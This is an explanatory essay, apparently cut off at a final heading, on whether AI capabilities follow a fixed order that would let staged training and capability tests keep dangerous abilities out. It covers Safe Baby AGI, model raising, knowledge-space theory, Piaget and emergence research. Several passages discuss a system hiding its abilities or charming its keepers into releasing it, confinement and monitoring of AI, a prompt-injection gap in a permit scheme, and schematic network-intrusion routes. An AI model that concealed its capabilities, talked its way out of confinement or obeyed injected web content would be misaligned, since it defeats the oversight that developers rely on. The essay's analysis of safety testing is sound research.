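# Whether AI capabilities come in a known order that would let staged development keep dangerous ones out

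## What developmental gating is and the argument behind it

Developmental gating is a proposal for keeping dangerous capabilities out of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A developer would build a system in stages, moving to the next stage only after the system passed a set test. The proposal rests on the hope that dangerous capabilities come late and depend on simpler ones, so a developer could watch for the simpler ones and stop in time. The idea comes from schooling, where pupils learn arithmetic before algebra and a school can make a pupil repeat a year.

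A capability is defined broadly here as anything people can get a system to do reliably with realistic prompting, tools or light further training, even if the system doesn't do it by default. For example, a model that refuses to write attack software but writes it after a day of extra training has that capability. A dangerous capability could contribute directly to catastrophic harm, such as the ability to attack a computer network with no human help. Gating therefore targets what a system can do, whereas much safety training targets its usual behavior.

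A gate is the decision point between two stages, and it consists of a test, a passing mark and a consequence. Suppose a developer wants a model that programs well but cannot break into networks unaided. The first stage ends when the model can write and correct ordinary programs. In the second, it will practise running commands on live machines. Between the two, the developer gives it fifty short programs, each with a security flaw to find and exploit. The passing mark is a ceiling, so the model may go on if it exploits no more than five. If it exploits more, the developer halts training, goes back to an earlier saved copy, removes the material that seems to have taught the skill, and trains again. Without this consequence, the test would only be a measurement. A gate can instead set a floor, so that a system advances only once it has learned something, such as honesty.

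### Gates on training and gates on release

Most leading AI systems today have a language model at their centre. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the next word or piece of a word. In *pretraining*, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to improve its predictions. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, describe the result as an extremely powerful auto-complete and hold that the model absorbs the overwhelming majority of its patterns of reasoning during pretraining. In *fine-tuning*, the developer continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often good answers to users' requests. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them,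 and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to make models helpful and cautious, and to improve skills such as programming, where a program can check the work. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model that testers can examine and the developer can return to.

Checkpoints make gating technically possible. Little else in ordinary pretraining resembles a series of stages because, as Aydin and colleagues point out, developers usually shuffle the text at random. A single training step may include both a chemistry paper and a nursery rhyme.

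A gate before further training determines whether a model keeps learning, while a gate before release determines whether people outside the company may use a trained model. A release gate cannot keep a capability out of the model, because the model already has it by the time of the test. The model's weights are also on the developer's computers, where staff can use them and thieves can try to copy them. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared developers' safety policies and found conditions for halting development as well as deployment, with tests typically during training, before release and after it. The policies tie these conditions to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen safeguards or halt. They also include commitments to secure the weights against theft, which would be unnecessary if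 withholding a model from release were enough.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that leading AI companies gate development in five steps. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. The capability is then analyzed and precautions are set up. The paused work resumes only if certain conditions are met. This pause starts only after a model has the dangerous capability. Developmental gating is more ambitious because it would stop the system earlier, at a *prerequisite*, which is a capability the system must have to acquire or exercise the dangerous one.

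Some writers on regulation also support acting early. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* calls safety testing before release necessary but not sufficient, partly because dangerous capabilities may emerge only after deployment, and urges policymakers to consider rules for the phase before development. But that reason also counts against training gates, because a test halfway through training would also miss a capability that appears only once many people use a model.

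### From Turing's child machine to *Safe Baby AGI*

The idea that a machine might grow up is as old as AI research. Turing (1950), the British mathematician who helped found computer science, wanted a machine that could converse well enough to pass for a person. He estimated that about sixty programmers might write the program in fifty years of steady work, and looked for a faster way. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another.

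Turing offered this as a route to intelligence, not as a safety measure, and he proposed no points at which a teacher should hold the machine back. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent, and he thought this would apply most strongly to the later part of its education. This matters for gating because gates that rely on behavioural tests have the same outside view of the machine, and the later gates are the closest to the danger.

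Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj brought stages into the discussion in 2008 with *Stages of Ethical Development in Artificial General Intelligence Systems*. They presented it at a workshop of AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks. They built on the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided children's mental growth into four stages. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) lists these as sensorimotor (up to age two), pre-operational (two to seven), concrete operational (seven to eleven), when logical thinking develops, and formal operational (eleven on), when abstract and scientific reasoning become possible. Goertzel and Bugaj matched levels of ethics to levels of thought. A pre-ethical mind has only erratic empathy. Conventional ethics, which includes a sense of fairness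 and the Golden Rule, rests on concrete operational thought, and mature ethics rests on formal operational thought. A further "enlightened" stage belongs to minds that can reflect on their own principles and revise them. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) describes the scheme as applicable to both natural and artificial intelligences.

Goertzel and Bugaj thus made an early claim that an artificial mind needs some abilities before it can have others. But their stages describe how a system advances, and none is meant to keep abilities from it. If Goertzel and Bugaj are right, a developer who held back abstract reasoning for safety would also hold back mature ethics, which is a difficulty for gating.

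Bieger, Thórisson and Wang made the child machine part of a safety argument in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015). They were answering people who wanted to slow or stop AGI research until theorists could guarantee that the result would be safe. Those people feared a "fast takeoff", in which a system of roughly human ability improves itself within seconds, hours or days, too fast for anyone to react. Bieger and colleagues replied that nobody can give such a guarantee. To count as general, a system must adapt to situations its designers did not foresee. Its behaviour will depend on its experience as well as its design, so even someone with the full source code could not predict it far ahead.

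Bieger and colleagues start their own argument from the limits on any thinking system. Computation takes energy, hardware and time, and intelligent computation also takes relevant knowledge. A newly started system has no experience and only the resources its makers give it, so it begins relatively harmless. To threaten humanity it would have to grow extremely powerful, and explosive growth would require more or better hardware, software, knowledge or skill. For example, once a system can both read and reach the internet, it can acquire vast amounts of knowledge. The makers can block such acquisitions by confining the system, raising it in a virtual world, resetting it or monitoring it. They should not find it difficult to notice a young system that is radically improving itself, gathering resources or learning harmful skills such as warfare. Even in the most grandiose predictions, no system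 goes from relatively harmless to existentially threatening in a single step, so the makers have an opportunity to intervene. Bieger and colleagues conclude: "We should only let the AI develop as far as we are comfortable with." They would use what they observe at each point to improve the system, including its safety.

The makers can also educate the system by teaching it peaceful ways of reaching goals and leading it through moral stages, for which the paper cites Goertzel and Bugaj. The paper also argues briefly for withholding skills, on the grounds that an AI is unlikely to consider using skills that it lacks and has never practised.

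Bieger and colleagues consider the objection that a clever system might charm its keepers into letting it out or hide how clever it is. They answer that an early, baby-level system will be able to do neither. That is plausible for the first gates but less so for each later one, and a developer who wants a useful system has to go well beyond the baby level. The paper is a short position statement that reports no experiments and specifies no tests. Bieger and colleagues expect harmful learning to be easy to spot, but they had no running AGI to observe. They also leave out human misuse, including the possibility that someone might deliberately teach a system what its developers held back.

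One way language models fit this picture badly is that they learn from written text from the start, and much of that text comes from the internet. A language model gets the first of the two acquisitions that Bieger and colleagues singled out, and much of the benefit of the second, during pretraining, before it is useful. A checkpoint from the first hours of pretraining is surely harmless. Whether gates can work depends on which capabilities appear between that checkpoint and the finished model, and in what order.

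### Model raising: ordering the data for the sake of values

Model raising, proposed by Aydin and colleagues, is the most direct recent descendant of the child machine. They argue that developers give a model its capabilities first and try to add values afterwards, which leaves the values shallow and easy to remove. They would rewrite the pretraining text as the experience of a single "I" that reads books, talks with teachers and has a family. They would also present the text in what they call a scaffolded order, from simple to complex, instead of shuffling it randomly. In their example, the model first reads simple definitions of honesty, then historical cases of corruption and their consequences, and later hard ethical dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.

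Aydin and colleagues propose ordering the training data, as gated training would require, but they don't aim to keep any capability out. An existing model would act as teacher and write all the training text for a student model, and they want it eventually to pass on all its knowledge and skills. The order is meant to give the values time to become established, and they hope that knowledge, skills and values will become much harder to separate. They present the proposal as food for thought and report no trial of it, so it offers no evidence yet that the order of the data controls what a model can do.

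*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) adds explicit rules to model raising by having a separate program compare the actions open to a system against a ranked list of ethical properties. The follow-up, *Secure Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026), comes closer to a gate in the everyday sense. A "student" system may use an outside tool or export data only with a permit from a "teacher". Each permit covers one kind of operation and expires after a single use or a set time, whichever comes first. Drechsler and Plump checked their small reference program across 6,262 reachable states and more than 72 million transitions, and found no breach of the security rules they had set. But in 21,708 cases, the program allowed a tool call or an export although nobody had confirmed where the instruction came from. A malicious web page could therefore steer a student that held a valid permit,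 so they closed the gap by requiring a confirmed source.

Such a permit restricts a student's actions without changing its capabilities. Anyone who ran a copy of the student outside the controlled environment could use all those capabilities. Developmental gating is meant to ensure that even the copy would lack the dangerous one.

### The five premises

That promise takes more support than *Safe Baby AGI* gave it. Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

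1. **The dangerous capability has prerequisites.** There must be something simpler that a system cannot do without on the way to the danger. If a system can reach the same capability in several quite different ways, the developer has to find something to block on every one of them.
2. **The prerequisites are known.** A developer has to name them before setting the gate, possibly for a capability that no system has yet shown. Some researchers speak here of precursory capabilities, smaller components that they think a model needs first.
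3. **Tests show whether a system has them.** A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill. It may also mean that the testers put the task badly, or that the model did worse than it could.
4. **Training can withhold them.** The developer must be able to teach everything else without teaching the prerequisite as a by-product. Some prerequisites are also the foundation of whatever makes the system worth building. Reading is an obvious one, and nobody will build a language model that cannot read.
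5. **A system denied them does not gain the capability later by other means.** After the last gate, users may train the model further, connect it to tools, hand it documents or set it to work alongside other models.

Bieger and colleagues argue for a version of the third premise and largely assume the first. They also remark that no single step leads from harmless to catastrophic, which adds a condition about timing. The prerequisite must appear early enough, and tests must be frequent enough, for someone to act before the system becomes catastrophic. Because they set misuse aside, they avoid much of the fifth premise, which is the hardest to ensure once a model is outside its developer's control.

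Prevention depends on all five premises. If one were false, a gate might still happen to work, but nobody would have grounds for relying on it. The premises also build on one another. For example, the prerequisites can be known only if they exist. So the probability that the whole argument holds is the probability of the first premise, times that of the second given the first, and so on. If each premise had a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the argument would have about a 59 per cent chance of holding (0.9 to the fifth power). A plan can therefore be unsafe even when each of its premises is likely to be true, particularly where one failure could be catastrophic.

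Delaying a dangerous capability requires weaker assumptions than preventing it. The fifth premise is unnecessary, because the developer has accepted a later arrival. The first premise can also be weaker. The blocked capability need not be indispensable to the dangerous one, as long as it lies on the quickest route and other routes take more time or money. Tests can miss some cases and withholding can sometimes fail, as long as both work often enough to cause a delay. A developer can even gain time without a theory of prerequisites, by pausing when the dangerous capability itself appears in a test, as *Coordinated Pausing* proposes.

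The value of such a delay depends on how people use it and on what others building similar systems do. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes using the time to study the capability and put precautions in place. Because one company's pause delays only its own model, the scheme also has other developers stop related work.

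## What a capability hierarchy would have to be for a gate to work

The first of the five premises, that a dangerous capability has prerequisites, is easy to confuse with weaker claims. "Capability A comes before capability B" can mean that a system cannot acquire B without A. It can also mean only that A usually appears earlier, that A makes B easier to learn, or that A is the easier of the two. Withholding A is sure to block B only in the first case.

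### Four meanings of "comes before"

Subtraction is a *necessary prerequisite* of written long division, because the method consists of repeated multiplication and subtraction. Preventing a pupil from learning subtraction would therefore also prevent them from doing long division on paper, however good the teaching. But the pupil could still get the answer from a calculator.

*Observed precedence* means only that A appeared before B. A pupil may learn the date of the Battle of Hastings years before learning to balance a chemical equation, but only because the school timetable put it first. A pupil who missed the history lesson would manage the chemistry just as well. Precedence is the easiest of the four relations to establish, since it only requires testing a series of checkpoints and noting when each capability appeared.

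A can also be an *aid to learning* B. Knowing Latin reduces the hours of study needed to learn Italian, yet Italian children learn Italian without it. Withholding Latin would increase those hours and might delay learning Italian, but would not prevent it. Chen and colleagues measured relations of this kind among the skills of language models in *Skill-it* (2023).

Finally, A may simply have *lower difficulty*. Counting is easier than multi-step reasoning for people, but it may not be for a language model. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ability inversion" for models that do well on advanced tasks but are unreliable on elementary ones, such as counting and simple symbol manipulation. The experiments it cites for this weakness date from 2024, and newer models may well count better. But a developer who had taken failure at counting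 as proof that those models couldn't do harder reasoning would have been wrong.

### What an order rules out

Mathematicians express prerequisites as a *partial order*. If B needs A and C needs B, then C needs A. Two different capabilities cannot each need the other, and by convention each capability counts as needing itself. The order is partial because there may be pairs in which neither capability needs the other. If there are no such pairs, the capabilities form a chain.

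For learning, the relevant order is the *surmise relation*. *Exploration Space Theory* (2026), a paper on recommending places to visit, defines A as coming before B if mastering B implies having mastered A. A teacher who sees a pupil solve B can surmise that the pupil has mastered A without testing it. A learner's *state* is the set of capabilities the learner has at a given moment. The order allows a state only if it includes every capability that comes before any capability in it.

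Five capabilities in a chain allow six states: none of them, the first, the first two, and so on up to all five. Without an order, they allow 32 (2 to the fifth power), because each may be present or absent whatever the others are. The chain rules out 26 of these combinations, which would make a gate informative, because a system that lacks the second capability must also lack the third, fourth and fifth. If the capabilities had no order, testers could not infer anything about the other four from finding one missing.

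The sociologist Louis Guttman gave this idea a statistical form in 1944. On a *Guttman scale*, or cumulative scale, anyone who passes a given question also passes all the easier ones, so you can work out every answer from the total score. If addition, multiplication tables, long multiplication and long division form such a scale, a pupil who scores three can do everything except long division. Real data rarely fit perfectly, so Guttman measured the fit as one minus the share of answers that break the pattern. If 100 pupils answer five questions each and 20 of the 500 answers break the pattern, the fit is 0.96.

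Researchers have found approximate Guttman scales for some specific skills, but always in a particular population. If every pupil follows the same timetable, knowing about the Battle of Hastings and balancing chemical equations may form a scale, even though neither depends on the other. Language models' skills could form a scale for a similar reason, because developers train many models on much the same text. A good fit is therefore evidence that one skill comes before another, but it does not show that a model trained differently would follow the same order.

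The fullest mathematical treatment comes from Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne, who founded the theory of knowledge spaces in 1985 to find out exactly which kinds of problem a student has mastered. A student's state is the set of problem types they have mastered, and a *knowledge structure* is the collection of states that students can be in. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne 2015) gives an example with ten types of algebra problem, from adding whole numbers to solving word problems with systems of equations. Their structure allows 34 states, out of the 1,024 that would be possible if the types could be mastered in any order. A full course in beginning algebra may have 650 items and many millions of states. ALEKS, a teaching system based on the theory, can still locate a student's state in about 25 to 35 questions, because each answer makes so many states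 unlikely.

The theory also predicts which items a student in a given state can learn next, called the state's *outer fringe*. Doignon and Falmagne estimate from hundreds of thousands of ALEKS assessments that students succeed in learning an item from their outer fringe with a probability of about 0.93. This is good evidence that students are ready for the items in the fringe. But a gate depends on learners being unable to jump to items beyond the fringe, and the success rate within the fringe does not test that.

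The surmise relation expresses a prerequisite only if the collection of states includes every state that any learner could reach. If it includes only the states observed so far, the relation expresses precedence.

### Routes and cut sets

A partial order cannot express alternative prerequisites. If A comes before B, every learner who has B also has A. But people often reach the same ability in different ways, so Doignon and Falmagne introduce the *surmise system*, which gives each item one or more sets of prerequisites. A learner must complete at least one set to master the item. In gating, each set is a *route*, a group of capabilities that together suffice for a further one.

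Suppose the dangerous capability D is getting into a company's network. One route combines A, finding an unknown flaw in the company's software, with B, writing a program that exploits it. The other combines C, writing a persuasive message to an employee, with E, building a copy of the login page that captures the employee's password. A real attack takes more than this. Even if D always requires one of these two routes, that rules out only nine of the 32 combinations of the five capabilities, the ones that contain D without a complete route to it.

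A developer who withholds only A leaves the other route open. Withholding B as well doubles the effort without changing the result.

| Withheld | Route A and B | Route C and E | Can the system reach D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | closed | open | yes |
| A and B | closed | open | yes |
| A and C | closed | closed | no |
| B and E | closed | closed | no |

A *cut set* is a set of capabilities whose absence blocks every route. It is minimal if restoring any one member reopens a route. Here the minimal cut sets are {A, C}, {A, E}, {B, C} and {B, E}. The two routes share no capabilities, so the developer must withhold one from each, which gives four combinations. A third separate route would force the developer to withhold a third capability. The choice of cut set also affects how valuable the system is. Few developers would want a language model that cannot write persuasively, so they would look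 first at {A, E} and {B, E}.

Gating is much easier if all routes share a capability, because that capability is a cut set by itself. One of the ten algebra items is writing the equation of a line given its slope and a point on it. According to Doignon and Falmagne, a student can reach this skill in three ways. All three include the same five items, among them plotting a point and adding whole numbers. Each also includes two of these three: dividing expressions with exponents, multiplying two binomials, and graphing a line. A teacher could therefore block the skill by withholding point-plotting alone, or by withholding any two of those three.

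It is odd that knowing exponents should help anyone write the equation of a line, but the way such structures are built may explain it. Doignon and Falmagne ask experienced teachers questions of one form: if a student has just failed every item in some set, is it practically certain that the student will also fail item q? A yes means that the set is a cut set for q, at least among the students the teacher has in mind. When they have enough test results, they estimate the answer from those instead, and count it as a yes if, among students who failed every item in the set, the share who also fail q exceeds a chosen threshold. A structure built this way may include regularities of the school curriculum as well as true prerequisites.

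For m items there are m(2^(m−1) − 1) possible questions, which is 5,110 for ten items and more than ten million for twenty, but the answers already given usually settle most of the rest. Reliability is a more serious difficulty for gating. Doignon and Falmagne report that teachers give useful answers about one failed item at a time but less reliable ones about sets of two or more. In the network example, the answer to every question about a single item is no. A system without A can still reach D through C and E, and the same reasoning applies to B, C and E individually. An expert who considered the candidates one by one would conclude that D has no prerequisites, because only questions about pairs reveal the cut sets.

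ALEKS can rely on an enormous number of test results, but a developer who wants to block a capability that no system has yet shown cannot. Every system tested so far fails at D, including every system that lacks both A and C and every system that lacks any other pair. The data would therefore confirm every proposed cut set equally well.

Suppose now that the developer has cut both known routes to D, but there are 20 other possible routes that nobody has examined, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being open. The probability that all 20 are closed is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. There is therefore about a 64 per cent chance that the system can still reach D, even though each route is very probably closed. For 90 per cent confidence that all 20 are closed, each route's chance of being open would have to fall to about half of one per cent.

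These figures are illustrative. Nobody has counted the routes to any dangerous capability, and it is a strong assumption that the routes are independent. If all 20 routes depended on one further skill and opened or closed together, the probability that none was open would be 95 per cent. If the dependence were weaker, there might be an even chance that all the routes were closed and an even chance that each was independently open with a probability of 10 per cent. Each route would still have a 5 per cent chance of being open overall, and the probability that none was open would be about 56 per cent. If exactly one route were always open, that probability would be zero.

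Routes to the same danger probably share ingredients such as programming, so the true figure may well be better than 36 per cent. But shared ingredients also mean that when a block fails, many routes are likely to open at once, so a developer who finds and closes one of them gains very little.

### Piaget's stages as a test case

Psychologists have tested a claim of this kind about children for decades. As Winstanley (2022) explains in *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages*, Piaget held that children may pass through the stages of thought quickly or slowly but cannot skip one, because each is a prerequisite for the next. *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (Brainerd, 1978) quotes a 1960 passage in which Piaget accepted that children in New Guinea might grasp Euclidean geometry much earlier or later than children in Geneva. But he insisted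 that children everywhere must first grasp topological ideas, such as whether a point lies inside a closed curve, and that one could not speak of stages if the order varied with the environment.

Much of the evidence comes from conservation tasks. *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* describes the number task, in which an experimenter shows a child two rows with equally many objects and then spreads one row out. Young children think the longer row has more. From about six or seven, they understand that the number has not changed. In other versions, the experimenter changes the shape of something and asks whether its amount of matter, weight or volume is still the same.

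In Piaget's theory, the tasks on matter, weight and volume all require the same mental structure, so a child who can do one should be able to do them all. But Winstanley reports that children on average master matter first, then weight, then volume. Piaget called such a lag between tasks of one stage *horizontal décalage*. In 1968 he attributed it to the "resistance of the objects", meaning that some materials are harder to think about than others. Winstanley finds this explanation unsatisfactory as it stands because it leaves open how an object resists.

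Culture affects the pattern too. The psychologist Pierre Dasen compared Inuit, Aboriginal Australian and Ebrié children, the last from farming communities in Ivory Coast. The Inuit and Aboriginal children, whose communities lived by hunting and gathering, acquired spatial concepts sooner. The Ebrié children acquired conservation sooner, though the difference was less clear. A child could be at the concrete operational stage by one test and below it by another, and which test the child passed first depended on upbringing. Winstanley cites similar evidence from training, where practice on one kind of task improved performance on it but not on tasks that supposedly used the same structure. As such results accumulated in the 1970s, many researchers gave up the stage models.

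Defenders still held that the stages come in a fixed order, but no longer that they come at fixed ages. Dasen's 1972 summary, which he still thought largely correct in 1981, reported that most studies supported the order of the stages and the kinds of explanation that children gave at each, though the ages varied considerably. Group averages followed the order of matter, weight and volume, but some children did not. Winstanley proposes treating stages as "fuzzy", so that a child can belong to a stage to a degree between zero and one. He argues that a fixed sequence in theory is compatible with great variety in practice.

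That may save the theory, but it does little to make a gate work. A developer needs to know whether one particular ability is out of reach, and can't tell that from a broad stage label when some of the stage's tasks come much earlier than others. An order in the averages is not enough either. In the cross-cultural studies that Winstanley describes, researchers tested children of different ages once each and did not follow individual children as they grew. An average can show the expected order even if some children master the tasks in the reverse order, and a single exception is enough to refute the claim that one task is a necessary prerequisite for another.

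Brainerd doubts that even the surviving sequence shows what Piaget wanted it to show. He argues that many of Piaget's sequences are "measurement sequences", in which the later behaviour consists of the earlier one plus something more. Piaget's stages of number seem to be an example. At the second stage, a child can match two sets of objects one to one. At the third, the child can do that and also knows that the sets still match after someone moves the objects. No child could reach the third stage before the second, because passing the third includes passing the second.

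This is a weakness for psychology, since the order follows from the definitions and reveals nothing about how minds develop, but it partly helps gating. If a dangerous capability contains a simpler one, withholding the simpler one is certain to block the dangerous one. The developer only has to make sure that the simpler capability is needed for the danger itself, not just to pass the test. For example, a test of hacking may require the model to write its own attack program, while a real attacker could download one.

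Brainerd also warns that a stage explains nothing unless someone can measure its cause separately. If the only sign that a child is at stage two is that the child fails certain tasks, it is circular to say that the child fails them because of being at stage two. A developer would make the same mistake by calling a model safe because it was at an early stage, if the only evidence of its stage was its test scores.

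### Whether a human order carries over to machines

An order that comes from the task itself should apply to any learner. Written long division includes subtraction, for example, whether a child or a machine does it. But much of the human order comes from other sources, such as brain growth, bodily needs and school customs, and a language model has none of these. In Piaget's first stage, children learn by moving and handling things, and he thought all later development depended on this. Models trained only on text never do this, yet they can solve algebra problems. For a gate, it is enough that they get the answers, even if they do not reason as an adolescent does.

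A taxonomy published by Fang and colleagues in July 2026 sorts the abilities of language models into 14 domains and 91 narrower skills. The domains form three layers. Perception, attention and memory are at the bottom. The middle layer holds two kinds of language competence, reasoning, emotion, and the ability to infer what others think and want. Planning, moral reasoning, creativity and three other domains are at the top. Fang and colleagues placed each domain according to developmental precedence, or how early the ability emerges in people, and functional support, meaning that performance on the higher ability typically draws on the lower one. Where the two criteria disagreed, they gave more weight to functional support. They treat the human developmental order as supporting evidence and do not claim that language models follow it.

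Even functional support falls short of what a gate requires, because a capability B that typically draws on A may sometimes do without it. Fang and colleagues say that their procedure does not validate the proposed dependencies. Their large dataset does not validate them either, because it records what researchers study. Among 15,934 papers on language models, 1,864 dealt directly with both semantic language competence and reasoning, about two and a half times as many as expected by chance. This overlap does not show whether a model needs one ability to acquire the other.

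Even if the layers turned out to be true prerequisites, a developer would have few places to put a gate. The lower layers hold memory, language and reasoning, which no developer could do without. Planning, which many dangerous capabilities clearly involve, is in the top layer with moral reasoning, so a gate low enough to stop planning would probably stop moral reasoning too. The same problem arises with Goertzel and Bugaj's stages of ethics.

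Fang and colleagues call for experiments to test the dependencies. They suggest improving a lower ability to see whether a higher one reliably benefits. A positive result would show that the lower ability helps a model learn the higher one. They also suggest ablations, in which researchers remove something and observe what is lost. These come closer to what gating needs. In the decisive experiment, researchers would keep the lower ability out from the start, train the model hard on everything else, and see whether the higher ability appears anyway.

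## Whether language models acquire skills in a fixed order

Developers usually shuffle the text used in pretraining, so it doesn't teach skills in a planned order. If models still learn skills in a regular order, that order must come from the mix of text, the training method or the skills themselves. The source matters for staged development because only an order that comes from the skills themselves should stay the same under any change in training.

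### Why training might produce an order

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that language models learn to predict a word from short sequences before they use longer ones. But they note that researchers often leave "simple" undefined, and that measures of how complicated a pattern is do not carry over to whole tasks. A developer could therefore expect a model to learn simple things first, but could not use this to draw up a list of checkpoints for staged development.

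In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed a more specific account, the *quantization model*. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a language model learns separate skills, or quanta, starting with those that most reduce its total prediction error. Suppose one skill improves one prediction in 1,000, and another improves one in 100,000 by the same amount. The first reduces the average error a hundred times as much, so the model learns it first. The model learns each skill abruptly, but a few skills are very common and many are rare, and their many small effects combine to produce a smooth curve of improvement.

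In this account, models learn skills in order of how useful they are for predicting the training text, so the order depends on the text. Adding a lot of text on computer security would make the skill of exploiting software flaws more useful, and the model would learn it sooner. The theory typically treats skills as independent, so an early skill need not be a prerequisite for a later one, and withholding the first would not block the second. Quanta would also be a poor basis for staged development because researchers can look for them only after training, and what they find often matches no skill that a person could name.

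*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) offers a theory in which skills depend on one another. The model first learns concepts from texts. It can learn a concept from a text when it already knows every other concept in that text, so each new concept can make more texts useful. Skills are arranged in levels. To acquire a skill, the model needs at least one concept linked to that skill and all of its prerequisite skills on the level below.

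This structure would be nearly ideal for a developer, because blocking any one prerequisite would block the skill. But Nayak and Varshney assume this structure without testing it. Even in their theory, the bottom layer is hard to block, because many texts may teach the same concept and any one of several concepts may be enough for a skill.

In their theory, a model can combine two skills on the same level if it has the prerequisites of both and has seen the two together often enough. It can also combine skills it has never seen together if each has appeared with a third. For example, persuasive writing often appears with advertising, and advertising often appears with web design. Even if a developer deleted every text that joins persuasion to web design, the model could still combine them to build a convincing fake login page.

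As the training text grows, more pairs of skills become linked. Above a certain density of links, most skills suddenly join one large network, and the model can combine nearly any of them. Nayak and Varshney use this to explain sudden jumps in performance and the flat stretches between them, since a task that draws on diverse skills can improve in several bursts. If they are right, a flat score on a dangerous task does not mean that the model has reached its limit.

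In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Arora and Goyal study how quickly a model learns to use several skills at once. They assume that understanding a passage requires a few skills drawn at random. One of their examples is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Working out who "they" are requires understanding pronouns, cause and effect, and what councils and demonstrations are like. They define a model's competence in a skill as its success rate on comprehension questions about passages that need that skill.

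Arora and Goyal start from *scaling laws* instead of analysing the training process itself. These formulas, which researchers fitted to experiments, relate a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of training text. Part of the error is unavoidable, because people could have continued the text in many ways. The rest, the excess error, falls by about half when the size and the text both grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on comprehension questions closely follow the excess error.

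Their main result is that if a model is reasonably competent at single skills, a tenfold increase in both its size and its training text will make it at least as competent at pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase in both will do the same for groups of four. Training computation grows roughly with size multiplied by text, so each step takes about a hundred times as much computation as the one before.

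The proof joins passages in pairs and counts a joined passage as wrong if the model makes a mistake on either half. Joining at most doubles the error rate. If the larger model has half the excess error of the smaller one, its error rate on joined passages is therefore no higher than the smaller model's on single passages. Each joined passage also needs twice as many skills, which form random pairs. The theory's guarantee for single skills in the smaller model therefore holds for pairs of skills in the larger one.

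With 10,000 basic skills, there are more than 400 trillion groups of four, far more than any training text could contain. A model that is competent in even a tenth of these groups must have learned many that it never saw. A gate that relies on removing demonstrations of a dangerous combination may therefore achieve little if the model still learns the component skills. The same result limits the delay between learning those skills and being able to combine them. Arora and Goyal prove only a minimum, so combinations may arrive sooner than their figures suggest.

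But the guarantee covers most groups of skills, not all, so a particular dangerous group could be an exception. The theory also puts all basic skills on one level, so it does not address whether one basic skill requires another.

### Gradual parts and a sudden whole

A combination of skills can appear suddenly even when each skill improves slowly. For example, suppose a network attack takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability p^10.

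| Reliability of each step | Success with one try at each step | Success with one retry after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 39% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 97% | 74% | 99% |

When each step is 70 per cent reliable, one more percentage point of reliability on every step adds less than half a point to the success rate of the whole attack, compared with eight points when each step is 97 per cent reliable. If the reliability of each step rises by five points per checkpoint, it goes from 80 to 95 per cent in three checkpoints, and the attack's success rate rises from 11 to 60 per cent.

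Warning, like gating, depends on knowing the parts of a dangerous ability. Many people reasonably expect that, because language models have improved little by little, such an ability will first appear in a weak form and leave time to respond. A developer who knows that an attack has ten steps and measures each one does get this warning. When the success rate on each step reaches 80 per cent, the developer can calculate that the whole attack will succeed half the time once that rate reaches about 93 per cent. But a developer who tests only the whole attack and sees a score of 3 per cent may conclude that the model is incapable.

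The retries in the table matter because they require no change to the model. A program that lets the model notice a failed step and try again can quickly raise its success rate from 3 to 39 per cent. Repeating the whole attack also helps. At 3 per cent per attempt, fifty independent attempts give about a 76 per cent chance of at least one success, which may be enough for an attacker who loses nothing by failing. These figures assume that each try is independent, so retrying won't help if the model fails at the same hard step every time.

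The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about *emergence*. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that such jumps were an illusion created by how researchers scored answers. As Nayak and Varshney summarise the objection, accuracy counts an answer as either right or wrong, which hides the progress in between. A finer measure, such as the number of word pieces someone would have to change to correct the answer, improves smoothly as models grow. The table shows why if its steps are treated as the digits of a ten-digit answer that is marked correct only when every digit is right.

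Nayak and Varshney accept this point about scoring but reply that an underlying quantity, such as the ability to combine skills, can still jump. Their evidence is their own mathematical model, so it shows only that such a jump is possible. Arora and Goyal wrote in 2023 that researchers generally accept that performance on most tasks improves gradually, and they prefer the term "slow emergence".

Even if Schaeffer's argument is correct, developers may still have to prepare for sudden danger, because many harms occur only when a whole task is completed. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps in an intrusion is usually still outside the network. A finer measure is better for forecasting, because it shows progress while the model still fails, but a score that counts only complete successes tracks the damage more closely.

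### The order in which ten models learned 91 tasks

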